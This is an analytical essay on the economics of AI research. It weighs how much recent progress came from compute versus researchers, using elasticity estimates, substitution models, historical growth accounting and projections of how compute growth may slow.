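The higher threshold depends heavily on how fast the staff grows. If staff grows 2.3-fold, as in Ho and Whitfill's calculation, the higher threshold rises from 2.6-fold to 5.6-fold, and OpenAI's compute no longer exceeds it. The lower threshold rises only to 1.5-fold.

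The estimates of staff growth differ, partly because they cover different companies and years. Anthropic, for example, started from a much smaller base than OpenAI. Epoch AI is the source of both the 1.6-fold figure and part of the range of two- to threefold a year that Cunningham and colleagues give for leading companies.

A larger problem is that these figures all count total employees, not just researchers. Since 2022 the companies have become large businesses with sales teams, lawyers and customer support. If those departments grew faster than research, total headcount exaggerates the growth of research labour, and compute's share of the growth in research effort is higher than 76 per cent. Cunningham and colleagues ask companies to publish better data that separate researchers from engineers and junior from senior staff.

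### When spending shares mislead

Even for one company in one year, the compute share depends on what counts as research. According to the press report behind the $1 billion figure, OpenAI spent three times as much on training compute as on research compute. But Josh You of Epoch AI estimated that only about 10 per cent of the roughly $5 billion OpenAI spent on research and development compute that year went to final training runs, so most of what the company called training must have been experiments of some kind. Counting everything except the final runs as research raises research compute to about $4.5 billion and, with the same salaries, the compute share to 87 per cent.

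Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, has a more basic objection, which is that spending on researchers and compute doesn't match what each seems to be worth. He guessed that doubling Anthropic's researchers would multiply its research output by 1.5, while doubling its chips would multiply it by only 1.18. These guesses imply elasticities of 0.58 for labour and 0.24 for compute, so a cost-minimising company would spend about 2.5 times as much on researchers as on research compute. Kwa thought Anthropic spent only 0.28 times as much, a ninth of the predicted ratio. In OpenAI's reported figures the ratio is 0.7, which would still be below the prediction by a factor of 3.5.

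Kwa's numbers are guesses, and a company's managers may know better, but the guesses and the budgets could both be right for several reasons. For example, salaries may be a small part of what a new researcher costs. A company that doubles its staff every year has to find, train and manage the new people, and its experienced staff do much of that work. If the full cost of an OpenAI employee were three times the salary, labour's share of the reported spending would rise from 41 to 68 per cent, and compute's elasticity would fall to 0.32.

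The budget also overstates compute's elasticity when accounts record salaries but leave out pay in company shares. The price of compute may be misleading in the same direction, since some compute comes through partnerships with cloud companies that are also investors. Companies may also buy chips for reasons other than this year's research, such as serving future customers or having hardware ready for when AI systems can do more of the research, and this would have the same effect. Counting non-research staff in the salary bill makes the budget understate compute's elasticity.

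The two-way split also leaves out inference used for research. Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on how much companies spend on it, but the amount was probably small in 2024. A budget from 2026 would need a third category for this spending, and the elasticities of staff and experiment compute would have to be lower as a result.

### Surveys and published papers

Another approach is to ask researchers what more compute would do. The team behind the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), which forecasts when AI systems will reach various levels of ability, used interviews and surveys. It concluded that ten times as much experiment compute would raise research effort 2.5-fold, and that a hundred times as many programmers would double it. Allowing for other kinds of research staff as well, a member of the team raised the second figure to threefold. The elasticities are

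compute: log₁₀ 2.5 ≈ 0.40  labour: (log₁₀ 3)/2 ≈ 0.24

The two values from the survey sum to 0.64 because the answers include the diminishing returns that λ captures in the ideas production function. Rescaled to sum to one, they are 0.63 and 0.37, close to the values from OpenAI's budget.

One person's estimate gives compute an even larger role. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* quotes a member of Google DeepMind's Gemini team, who guessed that ten times the compute would make the programme perhaps five times faster. That implies an elasticity of 0.70, although the speedup would presumably come from larger training runs as well as from more experiments.

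These answers depend partly on the budgets, because researchers who work at companies with large computing budgets and spend their days waiting for experiments will naturally see compute as the constraint. The wording of the question also affects the answers. If extra programmers help less and less as their number rises, a question about a hundredfold increase will produce a lower elasticity than Kwa's question about a doubling.

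Besiroglu, Emery-Xu and Thompson (2022), in *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D*, estimated elasticities from research results instead. They collected 151 models from papers published between 2012 and 2021 on two tasks, classifying images and locating objects in them. For each model, they measured the improvement over the older models that researchers were using as a baseline at the time. They measured it in log odds, so a rise in accuracy from 90 to 95 per cent counts as

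ln(0.95/0.90) + ln(0.10/0.05) ≈ 0.05 + 0.69 = 0.75

Unlike Douglas and Verstyuk's aggregate index, this measure gives the same result whether a benchmark reports accuracy or errors.

The human input was harder to measure, so Besiroglu and colleagues trained a neural network on 49,251 machine-learning papers to predict from the authors' track records how often a paper would be cited and the standing of its journal or conference. They made the network compress the information it used about the authors into a single number, which they took as the team's human capital. This number predicted the outcomes four to five times as well as common measures such as the authors' earlier citations.

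With both tasks combined, a one per cent rise in compute was associated with a rise of 0.15 to 0.18 per cent in the rate of progress, and the same rise in human capital with 0.28 to 0.30 per cent. The sum of these two elasticities, between 0.42 and 0.47, is an estimate of λ and implies that doubling both inputs would speed up progress by only 34 to 39 per cent. When the elasticities are rescaled to sum to one, compute's is 0.34 to 0.37.

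Besiroglu and colleagues nevertheless describe AI research as unusually dependent on capital, and compared with other sciences it is. Equipment typically makes up between 3 and 20 per cent of research spending in American science and engineering. The elasticity of capital can be high by the standards of laboratory science and still be only half that of researchers.

The human elasticity is less reliable than the compute elasticity because human capital has no natural unit. Changing the scale of an input changes the ratio of the elasticities, although changing the scale of the output does not. If the network had produced the square of its number, the human elasticity would have been about 0.14 instead of 0.28, equal to the compute elasticity. The compute figures are also imperfect, because they cover the model that a team published and probably leave out the trials that came before it. They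 therefore mix the benefit of a larger training run with the benefit of more experiments.

The next table applies each pair of elasticities to the same 3.7-fold annual growth in compute and to two of the estimates of staff growth.

| Basis of the estimate | Compute elasticity | Labour elasticity | α, rescaled | Compute's share of effort growth, staff growing 2.3-fold | Same, staff growing 1.6-fold |
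|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's 2024 spending | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 76% | 85% |
| Interviews and surveys | 0.40 | 0.24 | 0.63 | 72% | 82% |
| Thomas Kwa's guesses | 0.24 | 0.58 | 0.29 | 38% | 53% |
| Computer-vision papers | 0.15–0.18 | 0.28–0.30 | 0.34–0.37 | 44–47% | 59–62% |

If staff grew 1.6-fold a year, compute contributed more than labour in every row, including the two where labour has the higher elasticity. If staff grew 2.3-fold a year, labour contributed more in those two rows. Whether compute contributed more to the recent growth of research effort despite having the smaller elasticity therefore depends on how fast staff grew, which nobody outside the companies has measured properly.

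The budgets come from the relevant companies and years, whereas the vision papers cover a more academic field that had not yet scaled up. For current AI companies, I think a compute elasticity of 0.5 or more is more likely than 0.3, but Kwa's objection is a reason not to rule out the lower value.

### When one input runs short

All these estimates describe the mix of inputs at one time. To use them over a long period, the elasticities would have to stay constant while compute grew far faster than staff. The *constant elasticity of substitution* (CES) function drops that requirement:

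F = [a K^ρ + (1−a) L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ−1)/σ

The weight a is compute's elasticity at the starting point, where K and L both equal one. The elasticity of substitution, σ, determines what happens to it afterwards:

compute's elasticity = a K^ρ / [a K^ρ + (1−a) L^ρ]

When σ is exactly one, the function becomes Cobb-Douglas and the elasticity stays at a. When σ is 0.5, ρ is −1. Suppose the starting weights are equal, compute then grows 100-fold and labour tenfold. Compute's elasticity becomes

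(0.5/100) / (0.5/100 + 0.5/10) = 0.005/0.055 ≈ 0.09

It falls from 0.5 to 0.09 because researchers have become the scarce input. The table compares this case with two other values of σ.

| σ | Compute's elasticity after the change | Research effort (start = 1) | Effort after a further tenfold rise in compute alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (complements) | 0.09 | 18 | 20 |
| 1 (Cobb-Douglas) | 0.50 | 32 | 100 |
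| 2 (substitutes) | 0.76 | 43 | 303 |

With σ at 0.5, the last tenfold rise in compute increases effort by only 9 per cent, and effort cannot exceed 20 without more researchers, however much compute is added.

Fast growth in compute can shrink compute's own contribution. In the Cobb-Douglas case, compute supplies 67 per cent of the growth in effort throughout, because its log growth rate is twice that of labour. With σ at 0.5, compute also starts at 67 per cent, but its share falls to 17 per cent by the end, even though it is still growing twice as fast as labour. Its share over the whole period is 41 per cent. Applying compute's starting elasticity to the whole period would therefore greatly overstate its contribution, while applying its final elasticity would understate it.

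By the same formula, extra labour contributes less when labour grows faster than compute, which matters for forecasts about automated researchers. Five researchers from leading AI companies said in Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) that experiment compute would probably be a bottleneck even if their employers had 900 times as much cognitive labour.

### Estimating how well one input replaces the other

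There are plausible arguments for an elasticity of substitution between researchers and compute either above or below one. More or better researchers can partly replace compute by choosing experiments more carefully, designing them better and trying ideas at small scale first. But ideas eventually have to be tested, and testing takes compute. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* gives one reason experiments take so much of it, which is the need to check whether an algorithm still works at larger scale.

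Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu, in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to settle the matter with data on how companies respond to prices. With a CES function, the cheapest mix of inputs satisfies

K/L = [a/(1−a)]^σ × (p_L/p_K)^σ

If computing becomes ten times cheaper relative to staff, a company with σ at 0.5 raises its compute per employee 3.2-fold, so compute's share of spending falls. With σ at one, compute per employee rises tenfold and the shares don't change. With σ at two, it rises 100-fold and compute's share rises. The slope of ln(K/L) against ln(p_L/p_K) is an estimate of σ, where K/L is compute per employee and p_L/p_K is the price of staff relative to compute.

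Whitfill and Wu assembled 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Headcounts came from PitchBook, a business database. Wages came from the accounts of DeepMind and the early OpenAI, and otherwise from job advertisements and salary websites. For the price of compute, they used the cost per unit of computation of renting chips from each company's cloud provider. They compared each company with itself over time so that lasting differences between companies would not affect the result.

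The first version of the model uses raw compute, as in the equations above, and gives σ = 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34. That makes compute and labour strong substitutes. The second version replaces compute with the number of experiments a company can run at close to the size of its largest models:

E = x K / T

T is the compute used to train the company's released models. The factor x accounts for small experiments that predict the results of large ones, so x is 1,000 if researchers can learn what they need from runs a thousandth of the full size. This version gives σ = −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. A negative value is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ were zero, researchers and compute would be perfect complements, and extra researchers would add nothing without more frontier experiments.

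The two results come from the same companies and the same spending, but differ because the price of compute relative to wages fell by one measure and rose by the other. Suppose that wages stay constant, the price of computation falls tenfold and the largest models come to need 1,000 times as much compute. A single frontier-sized experiment then costs 100 times as much, even though raw computation is cheaper. Companies have been spending a growing share of their research money on compute. If raw computation is the right measure, they bought disproportionately more compute as it got cheaper, which is what you'd expect if it can substitute for researchers. But if the right measure is frontier-sized experiments, companies spent a larger share on compute even as it got more expensive, which suggests that researchers and compute are complements and companies can't do without either.

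### How far to trust the two estimates

The data on research compute are the weakest part. Whitfill and Wu had only a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024, and they applied that ratio to every company in every year. This makes the number of frontier experiments, E, the same everywhere apart from x, so one of the second version's two inputs does not vary. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that this could make the estimate badly wrong.

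The algebra shows how serious the problem is. If K is always T/3, then

ln(K/L) = ln T − ln 3 − ln L

Because the second regression already includes ln T as an explanatory variable, an estimate near zero means only that headcount hardly varied with relative prices for a given amount of training compute. The R² of 0.98 is expected because training compute appears on both sides of the regression. These results don't directly show what happens when researchers have more or fewer frontier experiments.

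The first estimate also has problems. Under the same assumption, it measures how much training compute per employee rose as computing became cheaper. Both trends continued steadily for a decade, as did the growth of compute and playing strength in chess, and companies had other reasons to scale up, such as evidence that larger models worked better.

Whitfill and Wu checked their estimates in several ways. Using only DeepMind, which has the best wage data, they get 2.30 for raw compute and −0.01 for frontier experiments. The estimates change little if they leave out 2024, when AI tools may already have helped with research, or if they predict each company's wages from local pay for skilled workers to remove the effect of the company's own success on its wages. If they use only data from 2020 onwards, the raw-compute estimate drops to 1.49 and its standard error doubles.

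The most important check accounts for better algorithms making experiments cheaper as well as final training runs, so that the effective price of research compute has fallen faster than rental prices. When Whitfill and Wu adjusted for this, the estimate for raw compute fell from 2.58 to 0.89, with a standard error of 0.10. They describe the results of all their checks as qualitatively similar, but this adjustment moves the estimate from above one to below it, and close to the Cobb-Douglas case. The frontier-experiments estimate hardly changes, because better algorithms reduce the cost of experiments and full training runs alike, and the two effects cancel out.

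Very low values of σ are hard to reconcile with research budgets if the input is raw compute. On Ho and Whitfill's figures, OpenAI's compute per employee grew about 1.6-fold a year, a rate that would produce a 90-fold rise over a decade. With σ at 0.5, compute could take 67 per cent of research spending at the end of such a decade only if it had taken more than 99 per cent at the start. Strong complementarity is credible only if researchers need frontier-sized experiments, whose number may hardly have grown. Some algorithms do show their full value only in large runs, but researchers also discard many ideas after small trials, so research as a whole probably falls between the two models.

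Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, now call these findings inconclusive. They suggest that companies give research teams random amounts of staff and compute and compare the results, perhaps using AI systems in place of some staff to save money. A cheaper option is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

However, a survey about doubling compute would have trouble separating the theories, because few managers could tell the outcomes apart. With equal starting weights, doubling compute alone raises research effort by 33 per cent if σ is 0.5, 41 per cent if it is one and 46 per cent if it is two. A tenfold increase multiplies research effort by 1.8, 3.2 and 4.3 respectively.

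## Can a history that credits compute fit a model that favours researchers?

The view that compute drove AI progress comes in large part from three texts by AI researchers. None of them estimates an elasticity or argues that a field with fewer researchers would have done as well.

### What the compute-centred history claims

Sutton (2019) argues in *The Bitter Lesson* that general methods which exploit computation have repeatedly beaten methods that build in human knowledge of a problem. He attributes this to the falling price of computation. Computing power barely changes during a single project, so researchers look for gains by encoding what they know. Over a longer period, far more computing power becomes available, and general methods overtake the hand-built ones. In a 1970s speech-recognition competition, for instance, statistical models that needed much more computation beat methods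 based on knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract.

This history is about which methods researchers should work on, not how many researchers a field needs. People built the winning systems as well as the losing ones. In the Cobb-Douglas function, Sutton's lesson mostly concerns productivity, A, because the same staff and chips achieve more when the staff choose methods that improve with scale. Leveraging computation is work that researchers do, so Sutton isn't dismissing them when he writes that "the only thing that matters in the long run is the leveraging of computation". He credits the success in speech recognition both to the arrival of massive computation and to the discovery of a way to use it.

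The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied a week later in *A Better Lesson*. According to TechTalks' *The real “Bitter Lesson” of artificial intelligence* (2022), he argued that Sutton's examples of brute force were themselves products of human ingenuity. One of his examples was the convolutional network, whose design assumes that an object looks the same wherever it appears in a picture. Sutton had already allowed for this in his essay by listing convolution among the few ideas that modern vision systems keep. Language models are a harder case for Sutton. Rogers (2026), in *The human knowledge loophole in the 'bitter lesson' for LLMs*, quotes him as saying in 2025 that they use massive computation but also a lot of human knowledge.

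The best-known figures come from Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez's *AI and compute* (OpenAI, 2018). They found that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, growing more than 300,000-fold. Doubling every two years would have given only a sevenfold increase, or about 15 per cent of the actual growth on a log scale. Better chips explain some of the rest, but *AI and compute* attributes the growth mainly to researchers finding ways to use more chips in parallel and being willing to pay for them. Until 2014, most of the results studied used one to eight graphics processors. Using many more brought diminishing returns until researchers developed methods that could use them all efficiently.

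The six-month doubling time that Douglas and Verstyuk quote comes from *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022). Sevilla and colleagues collected 123 milestone models and found that training compute doubled about every 20 months before 2010 and about every six months afterwards. From late 2015, training compute for a separate group of very large models doubled about every ten months. These figures don't measure how much the growth in compute contributed to AI progress. Sevilla and colleagues hope their data will help others work out how much of recent progress came from scale.

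### Why both accounts can be right

The history is about contributions to growth and the economic model is about elasticities, so by the break-even rule both can be right if compute grew fast enough. In Douglas and Verstyuk's data, compute grew fast mainly because its price fell.

Consider a laboratory with a compute elasticity of 0.2. To minimise its costs, it spends 20 per cent of its budget on compute and 80 per cent on researchers every year, whatever their prices. Suppose its budget grows by 5 per cent a year, wages stay constant and the price of computing halves every two years. Its log growth rates are then 0.049 for researchers and 0.049 + 0.347 = 0.396 for compute, and the growth contributions are

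compute: 0.2 × 0.396 ≈ 0.079  researchers: 0.8 × 0.049 ≈ 0.039

The laboratory in this example spends four-fifths of its money on people, yet compute supplies two-thirds of its input-driven growth. Its managers are therefore right to favour researchers, even though a historian would also be right to credit compute for most of that growth. At these prices, compute contributes more than researchers do as long as the budget grows by less than about 12 per cent a year. Leading AI companies have expanded much faster than that and spend most of their research money on compute, so the example fits an older, more academic field better than it fits OpenAI.

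Growth accounting also credits compute with gains that depended on earlier research. When engineers learn to spread a training run over a thousand chips instead of a hundred, training compute rises tenfold, and the accounting attributes the whole benefit to compute. It counts the engineers' work only as headcount, which doesn't measure their ingenuity.

This is partly a problem of measurement. Amodei and Hernandez studied compute because it is unusually easy to quantify, while algorithms and data are hard to track. For AlexNet, they counted the arithmetic operations directly and also estimated them from the number of chips, their speed and the length of the run. The two results differed by about 7 per cent.

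Nobody can check the quality of researchers in this way, and modest changes in it would noticeably alter compute's share of growth. In the earlier worked example, compute accounted for 78 per cent of input-driven growth. That share would fall to 71 per cent if the average researcher also became 5 per cent more productive each year, and rise to 89 per cent if rapid hiring lowered average productivity by 5 per cent a year.

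An estimated growth rate can be unreliable even when the figures for individual models are good. Sevilla and colleagues cite an analysis by Alex Lyzhov, who put the doubling time at more than two years between 2018 and 2020, because GPT-3 used only 1.5 times as much training compute as AlphaGo Zero, a Go program from 2017. With an elasticity of 0.2, a 3.4-month doubling time implies a growth contribution of 0.49 a year, a six-month doubling time 0.28, and a two-year doubling time 0.07. Sevilla and colleagues attribute the disagreement between estimates to small samples and to mixing ordinary models with very large ones.

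### Twice the speed or twice the compute

A short exchange on the forum LessWrong contains both views. In *Archimedes's Shortform*, Archimedes (2025) suggested that American limits on chip exports might speed up AI worldwide, because Chinese laboratories would concentrate on efficiency and publish their findings. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, doubted this. He thought experiment compute was one of the main drivers of algorithmic progress, perhaps the main one, and that its growth had recently mattered more than the growth of labour.

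Greenblatt's reasons were that compute had grown faster than staff, each additional employee was somewhat worse than the last, and research is hard to divide among more people. He also thought that more compute and faster workers brought similar returns at the current margin.

A user called cubefox replied that compute might have contributed more just because companies had expanded it more, helped by falling hardware costs. That wouldn't mean, cubefox argued, that a company with twice the compute would beat a rival with twice the researchers. Greenblatt agreed that labour was probably a somewhat more important input. He guessed that AI companies would be roughly indifferent between doubling their compute and having staff who worked 1.6 times as fast, though he also found 1.35 times plausible.

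These guesses imply a ratio of elasticities. If the two changes are equally valuable, then

(elasticity of speed) / (elasticity of compute) = ln 2 / ln 1.6 ≈ 1.5

Using 1.35 instead of 1.6 gives a ratio of 2.3. Speed therefore matters more than compute, but extra staff help less than extra speed because of the limits on parallel research. A reader commenting on *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* assumed that the benefit of extra parallel researchers grows only with the square root of their number. The comment was about AI researchers, but if the same penalty applied to people, it would halve both ratios, to about 0.7 and 1.2. One per cent more staff would then help about as much as one per cent more compute.

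Greenblatt's two statements are consistent on these numbers. The input with the highest elasticity is the speed at which researchers think and work, but that speed hardly changed before AI assistance, so it contributed almost nothing to growth. Headcount did grow, but OpenAI's compute grew about 1.5 times as fast in log terms, which exceeds both of the lower ratios. However, Greenblatt was guessing, and his trade-off gives less support to a compute elasticity of 0.2 than his remark about labour might suggest.

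### Where the accounts conflict

The two accounts no longer match when we use them to work out what would have happened in a different world, such as one where compute had stayed flat. In growth accounting, it seems we can subtract compute's contribution from the growth rate. In the worked example, that would leave output growing by 8 per cent a year instead of 42.

That subtraction assumes that productivity growth would have continued unchanged. Suppose productivity contributed as much as compute and researchers combined. Freezing compute would then have removed 39 per cent of all growth if none of the productivity growth depended on growing compute, 64 per cent if half of it did, and 89 per cent if all of it did. The historical record is the same in all three cases. MIT FutureTech's *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, a summary of work by Gundlach and colleagues, suggests that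 compute scaling may be behind much of what looks like algorithmic progress, which would put the loss towards the upper end. The loss would be smaller if researchers adapted to scarce compute.

*Rethinking LLM Advancement*, by Josephson and colleagues, examines whether language models would keep improving if computing power were frozen. In its experiments, three techniques that don't need scale together cut the compute required by a small model 3.5-fold. Some methods therefore do help small models, but researchers developed all three while compute was growing fast.

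The accounts also differ on whether extra researchers could have replaced the missing compute. If compute grew 1,000-fold and headcount tenfold over a decade, then in a Cobb-Douglas function with a compute elasticity of 0.2, a field with flat compute could have matched the result with 5.6 times as many researchers as it actually had. With a compute elasticity of two-thirds, it would have needed a million times as many. If the elasticity of substitution were 0.5, with equal starting weights, no number of researchers would have been enough, because research effort would have risen about 20-fold with the added compute but could never have more than doubled without it. In the main model of Whitfill and colleagues, labour cannot replace compute at all.

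*Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* addresses substitution with a thought experiment about a laboratory that has today's compute but fewer researchers and much less time for them to work. The post argues that anyone who expects this laboratory to make far less progress should also expect far more progress from one with many more and faster researchers. The inference is weaker than it looks. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 and equal starting weights, cutting labour to a tenth reduces research effort by 82 per cent, but ten times as much labour doesn't even double it. Someone can therefore believe both that researchers are essential and that more of them would soon run short of compute.

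### Why past data cannot settle it

Compute and staff grew together, so the data contain few cases of one changing without the other. Ho and Whitfill give log growth rates for OpenAI of 1.3 for compute and 0.85 for staff. If research output grew at 1.15 a year, a compute elasticity of 0.67 would explain this growth with no change in productivity. An elasticity of 0.2 would explain it equally well if productivity grew at 0.21 a year. Compute accounts for 76 per cent of all growth in the first case and 23 per cent in the second. Another ten years of equally steady growth would not help distinguish the two cases, because nobody observes productivity separately.

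Success also attracted investment. Josephson quotes Amodei's observation that companies usually spend more on training, not less, when they find a more efficient algorithm, because a more capable model is worth so much. A research discovery therefore leads to a larger training run, which may then get part of the credit.

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, by Whitfill and Wu, describes a similar problem that could affect its estimates of substitution. Suppose that researchers get better at using computers. Their wages rise because they are more valuable, and compute per employee rises because each can run more experiments. The data then look as if companies had bought compute to avoid expensive staff. The paper's check based on local pay removes this problem only if local pay affects a company's mix of inputs solely through the price of labour relative to compute.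 An AI boom that raises pay across a city could break that condition. For the version based on frontier experiments, local pay was also a fairly weak predictor, with a test statistic of 9.9, just under the conventional minimum of 10.

An unexpected event can sometimes separate causes that usually move together. *The De-democratization of AI* (2020) treats deep learning's success in the 2012 ImageNet contest as such an event, because it surprised the field and led to a sudden rise in the use of graphics processors. The event helps to show how demand for compute changed which organisations took part in AI research, which is the paper's subject. But it can't separate the effect of compute from the effect of ideas, because the winning entry combined a neural network with the chips that made it practical to train.

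Even perfect data wouldn't settle how to divide credit for joint effects, which the Shapley method splits only by convention. Suppose a system scores 10 points with old methods and old chips, 30 with new methods alone, 20 with new chips alone, and 100 with both. Without the new methods the field would lose 80 of its 90 points of progress, and without the new chips it would lose 70. It is therefore true both that methods were responsible for 89 per cent of the progress and that chips were responsible for 78 per cent, because most of the gain required the two together.

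### Evidence that could separate the inputs

The rival elasticities imply quite different rates of algorithmic progress for a laboratory with much less compute than its competitors but equally good staff. The table shows these rates relative to the competitors' rates, assuming the laboratory can't copy them and research effort translates directly into progress. The middle column uses 0.43, which the commenter on Josephson's post derived from survey answers.

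| Compute available | Elasticity 0.2 | Elasticity 0.43 | Elasticity 0.67 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-third | 80% | 62% | 48% |
| One-fifth | 72% | 50% | 34% |
| One-tenth | 63% | 37% | 21% |

Chinese companies come closest to this case. In *Keeping up with the GPTs*, Epoch AI describes many of them as having about a tenth of the compute of their American rivals. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* reports that DeepSeek trained V3 in 2.8 million chip-hours, while the largest version of Meta's LLaMA 3.1 took 30.8 million hours on more powerful chips. This comparison covers only the final training runs and reveals little about how much experimentation lay behind each model, so it is weaker evidence for ingenuity over compute than it appears.

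Chinese laboratories can also copy others by reading published research, hiring people who have worked elsewhere and training on the outputs of stronger models. Epoch AI guesses that training on these outputs can reduce the compute needed several-fold, though not by the full tenfold. Copying makes compute seem less important than it is. Differences in talent make it seem more important, because the laboratories with the most compute can probably attract the best people too. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn around $350,000 a year, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. Modern language models, scaling laws and reasoning models all came from OpenAI and Google, which had plenty of both compute and talent.

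*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* suggests checking whether progress comes mostly from laboratories with a lot of compute or repeatedly from the same researchers. Researchers who change employers would be especially informative. If they kept making discoveries after moving to places with less compute, that would be evidence for the importance of talent, although researchers don't move at random.

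A sudden limit on supply would be a cleaner test, because it changes compute for reasons unrelated to a laboratory's success. American export controls are an imperfect example, because they reduced compute less, and more gradually, than the dates of the rules suggest. According to RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025), the early rules allowed China to import chips that performed as well as the restricted ones, and companies also smuggled chips and stockpiled them before regulators closed the gaps. Greenblatt thought that well-enforced controls might cut Chinese companies' compute to a third. Estimating the elasticity from such a cut would require knowing the companies' actual compute before and after it, and separating their own discoveries from borrowed ones.

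The randomised trials that Cunningham and colleagues suggest would avoid most of these problems. The next table gives the predicted research effort of teams with four times the usual compute, four times the usual staff, or both, assuming the two inputs start with equal weight.

| Elasticity of substitution | Four times the compute | Four times the staff | Product of the two | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
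| 0.5 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 2.6 | 4 |
| 1 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 4.0 | 4 |
| 2 | 2.25 | 2.25 | 5.1 | 4 |

Teams that receive both inputs do better than the product of the separate gains would predict if the inputs are complements, and worse if they are substitutes. A trial would need many teams to detect the difference, because research results vary so much between projects.

Teams would also have to work without sharing their findings, which is hard to arrange inside one company. Ho and Whitfill, who propose a similar trial with random compute budgets, warn that testing whether an innovation works at the frontier takes enough compute for a frontier training run, so very few organisations could carry out the most informative version. A trial would measure what an extra researcher or chip is worth now, but it couldn't recover the elasticities of 2012, when a leading model could be trained on two graphics processors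 in less than a week.

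## What happens to progress when compute growth slows?

If compute's log growth rate halves, its contribution to output growth also halves, whatever its elasticity. With an elasticity of 0.2, compute adds 0.277 a year to output growth if it quadruples every year, but only 0.139 if it doubles. Compute's contribution can therefore fall sharply even if compute is as useful to researchers as ever.

### Steady growth that cannot last

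Income per person in the United States grew by about 1.8 per cent a year for 125 years, so steadily that many economists took this to be the economy's permanent rate. Jones (2002), in *Sources of U.S. Economic Growth in a World of Ideas*, argued that most of the recent growth came from two trends that must end: rising schooling, which is limited by lifespan, and a rising share of workers doing research, which cannot exceed 100 per cent. Between 1950 and 1993, the average American adult's schooling rose from about 8.5 to 12.5 years, and the share of workers doing research in five leading economies (the United States, Japan, West Germany, France and Britain) more than quadrupled.

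In Jones's model, growth in output per hour is approximately

0.07 × (years of schooling added per year) + γ × (growth of the research share) + γ × (growth of the workforce)

plus small terms for capital and for workers changing jobs. The 0.07 is the usual estimate that an extra year of schooling makes a worker 7 per cent more productive. The exponent γ measures how much more research raises output per hour in the long run. Jones chose γ = 0.268 so that the terms would add up to the observed growth.

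| Source of growth, 1950–93 | Yearly increase in the source | Contribution (points) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schooling | 0.09 years | 0.63 | 32% |
| Share of workers doing research | 3.6% | 0.97 | 49% |
| Size of the workforce | 1.2% | 0.32 | 16% |
| Capital and movement of workers | – | 0.08 | 3% |
| Total | – | 2.00 | 100% |

Only the workforce can keep growing indefinitely, so the long-run growth rate is about 0.3 per cent a year, less than a sixth of the observed rate. The research share and the workforce have the same exponent, but the research share contributed three times as much because it grew three times as fast. Since Jones picked γ to fit the total, the table is not a test of the model. But in a separate calculation with γ between 0.05 and 0.33, the workforce also accounts for no more than 20 per cent of growth.

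Jones calls this kind of growth a constant growth path, to distinguish it from a balanced growth path, which an economy could follow forever. While a constant growth path lasts, it looks the same as a balanced one, so a straight line on a logarithmic chart of American incomes or training compute is no evidence that the trend can continue.

The slowdown can also be gradual. In one of Jones's middle cases, if the research share stopped rising, productivity growth would take 26 years to halve, and other plausible values give 3 to 82 years. Another source of growth may also replace the one that slows. Much of America's nineteenth-century growth came from rising investment in physical capital. When that rise ended, growth didn't slow, because schooling and research began to expand. Fernald and Jones, in *The Future of US Economic Growth*, add that China, India and other emerging economies could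 keep the world's research workforce growing quickly for another few decades.

### The long-run growth rate of compute

The same kind of split works for a leading AI company's compute, which is the product of four factors: the size of the world economy, the share of it spent on AI hardware, the computing power each dollar buys, and the company's share of all AI compute. Neither share can exceed 100 per cent.

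The company's share could reach its limit fairly soon. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together had 15 to 20 per cent of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. If they started at 20 per cent and quadrupled their compute every year while the world's total tripled, their share would double in about two and a half years and reach roughly 80 per cent within five years.

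After that, quadrupling every year would require the world to more than double its spending on AI hardware every year, even with better chips. This spending is already close to 1 per cent of world output. If it doubled every year while the economy grew by 3 per cent, it would equal all of world output in about seven years. By contrast, the share of workers doing research in Jones's analysis was still below 1 per cent and growing by only 3.6 per cent a year, so it was far from its limit.

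Epoch AI estimates that AI chips have historically provided about 30 per cent more computing power per dollar each year. If that continued while both shares stopped rising and the economy grew by 3 per cent a year, purchases of compute would grow by 34 per cent a year, a log growth rate of 0.29 instead of 1.39. In the earlier example, with a compute elasticity of 0.2 and 10 per cent more researchers every year, compute's contribution would fall from 0.277 to 0.058, less than the 0.076 from researchers. Compute's share of input-driven growth would fall from 78 to 43 per cent, and output would grow by 14 per cent a year instead of 42. If chips improved by only 10 per cent a year, compute's share would be 25 per cent.

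Compute growth would fall to this slower rate gradually. Suppose chip purchases have doubled every year and now stand at 8 million a year, so buyers have accumulated about 16 million chips. If purchases then stay at 8 million a year, the stock still grows by 50 per cent in the first year, 33 per cent in the second and 25 per cent in the third, ignoring chips that wear out.

### Is compute growth slowing yet?

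Figures for late 2026 show no clear slowdown in compute growth at the leading companies. Epoch AI reported in November that Anthropic's spending on compute was growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. The computing capacity of the world's largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

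The argument for expecting a slowdown depends largely on construction times. In September 2025, Epoch AI estimated how long a company has to wait for more compute at different levels of investment.

| What the company needs | Investment in compute | Waiting time |
|---|---|---|
| Rented chips | Under $30 million | Almost none |
| Its own chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About 6 months |
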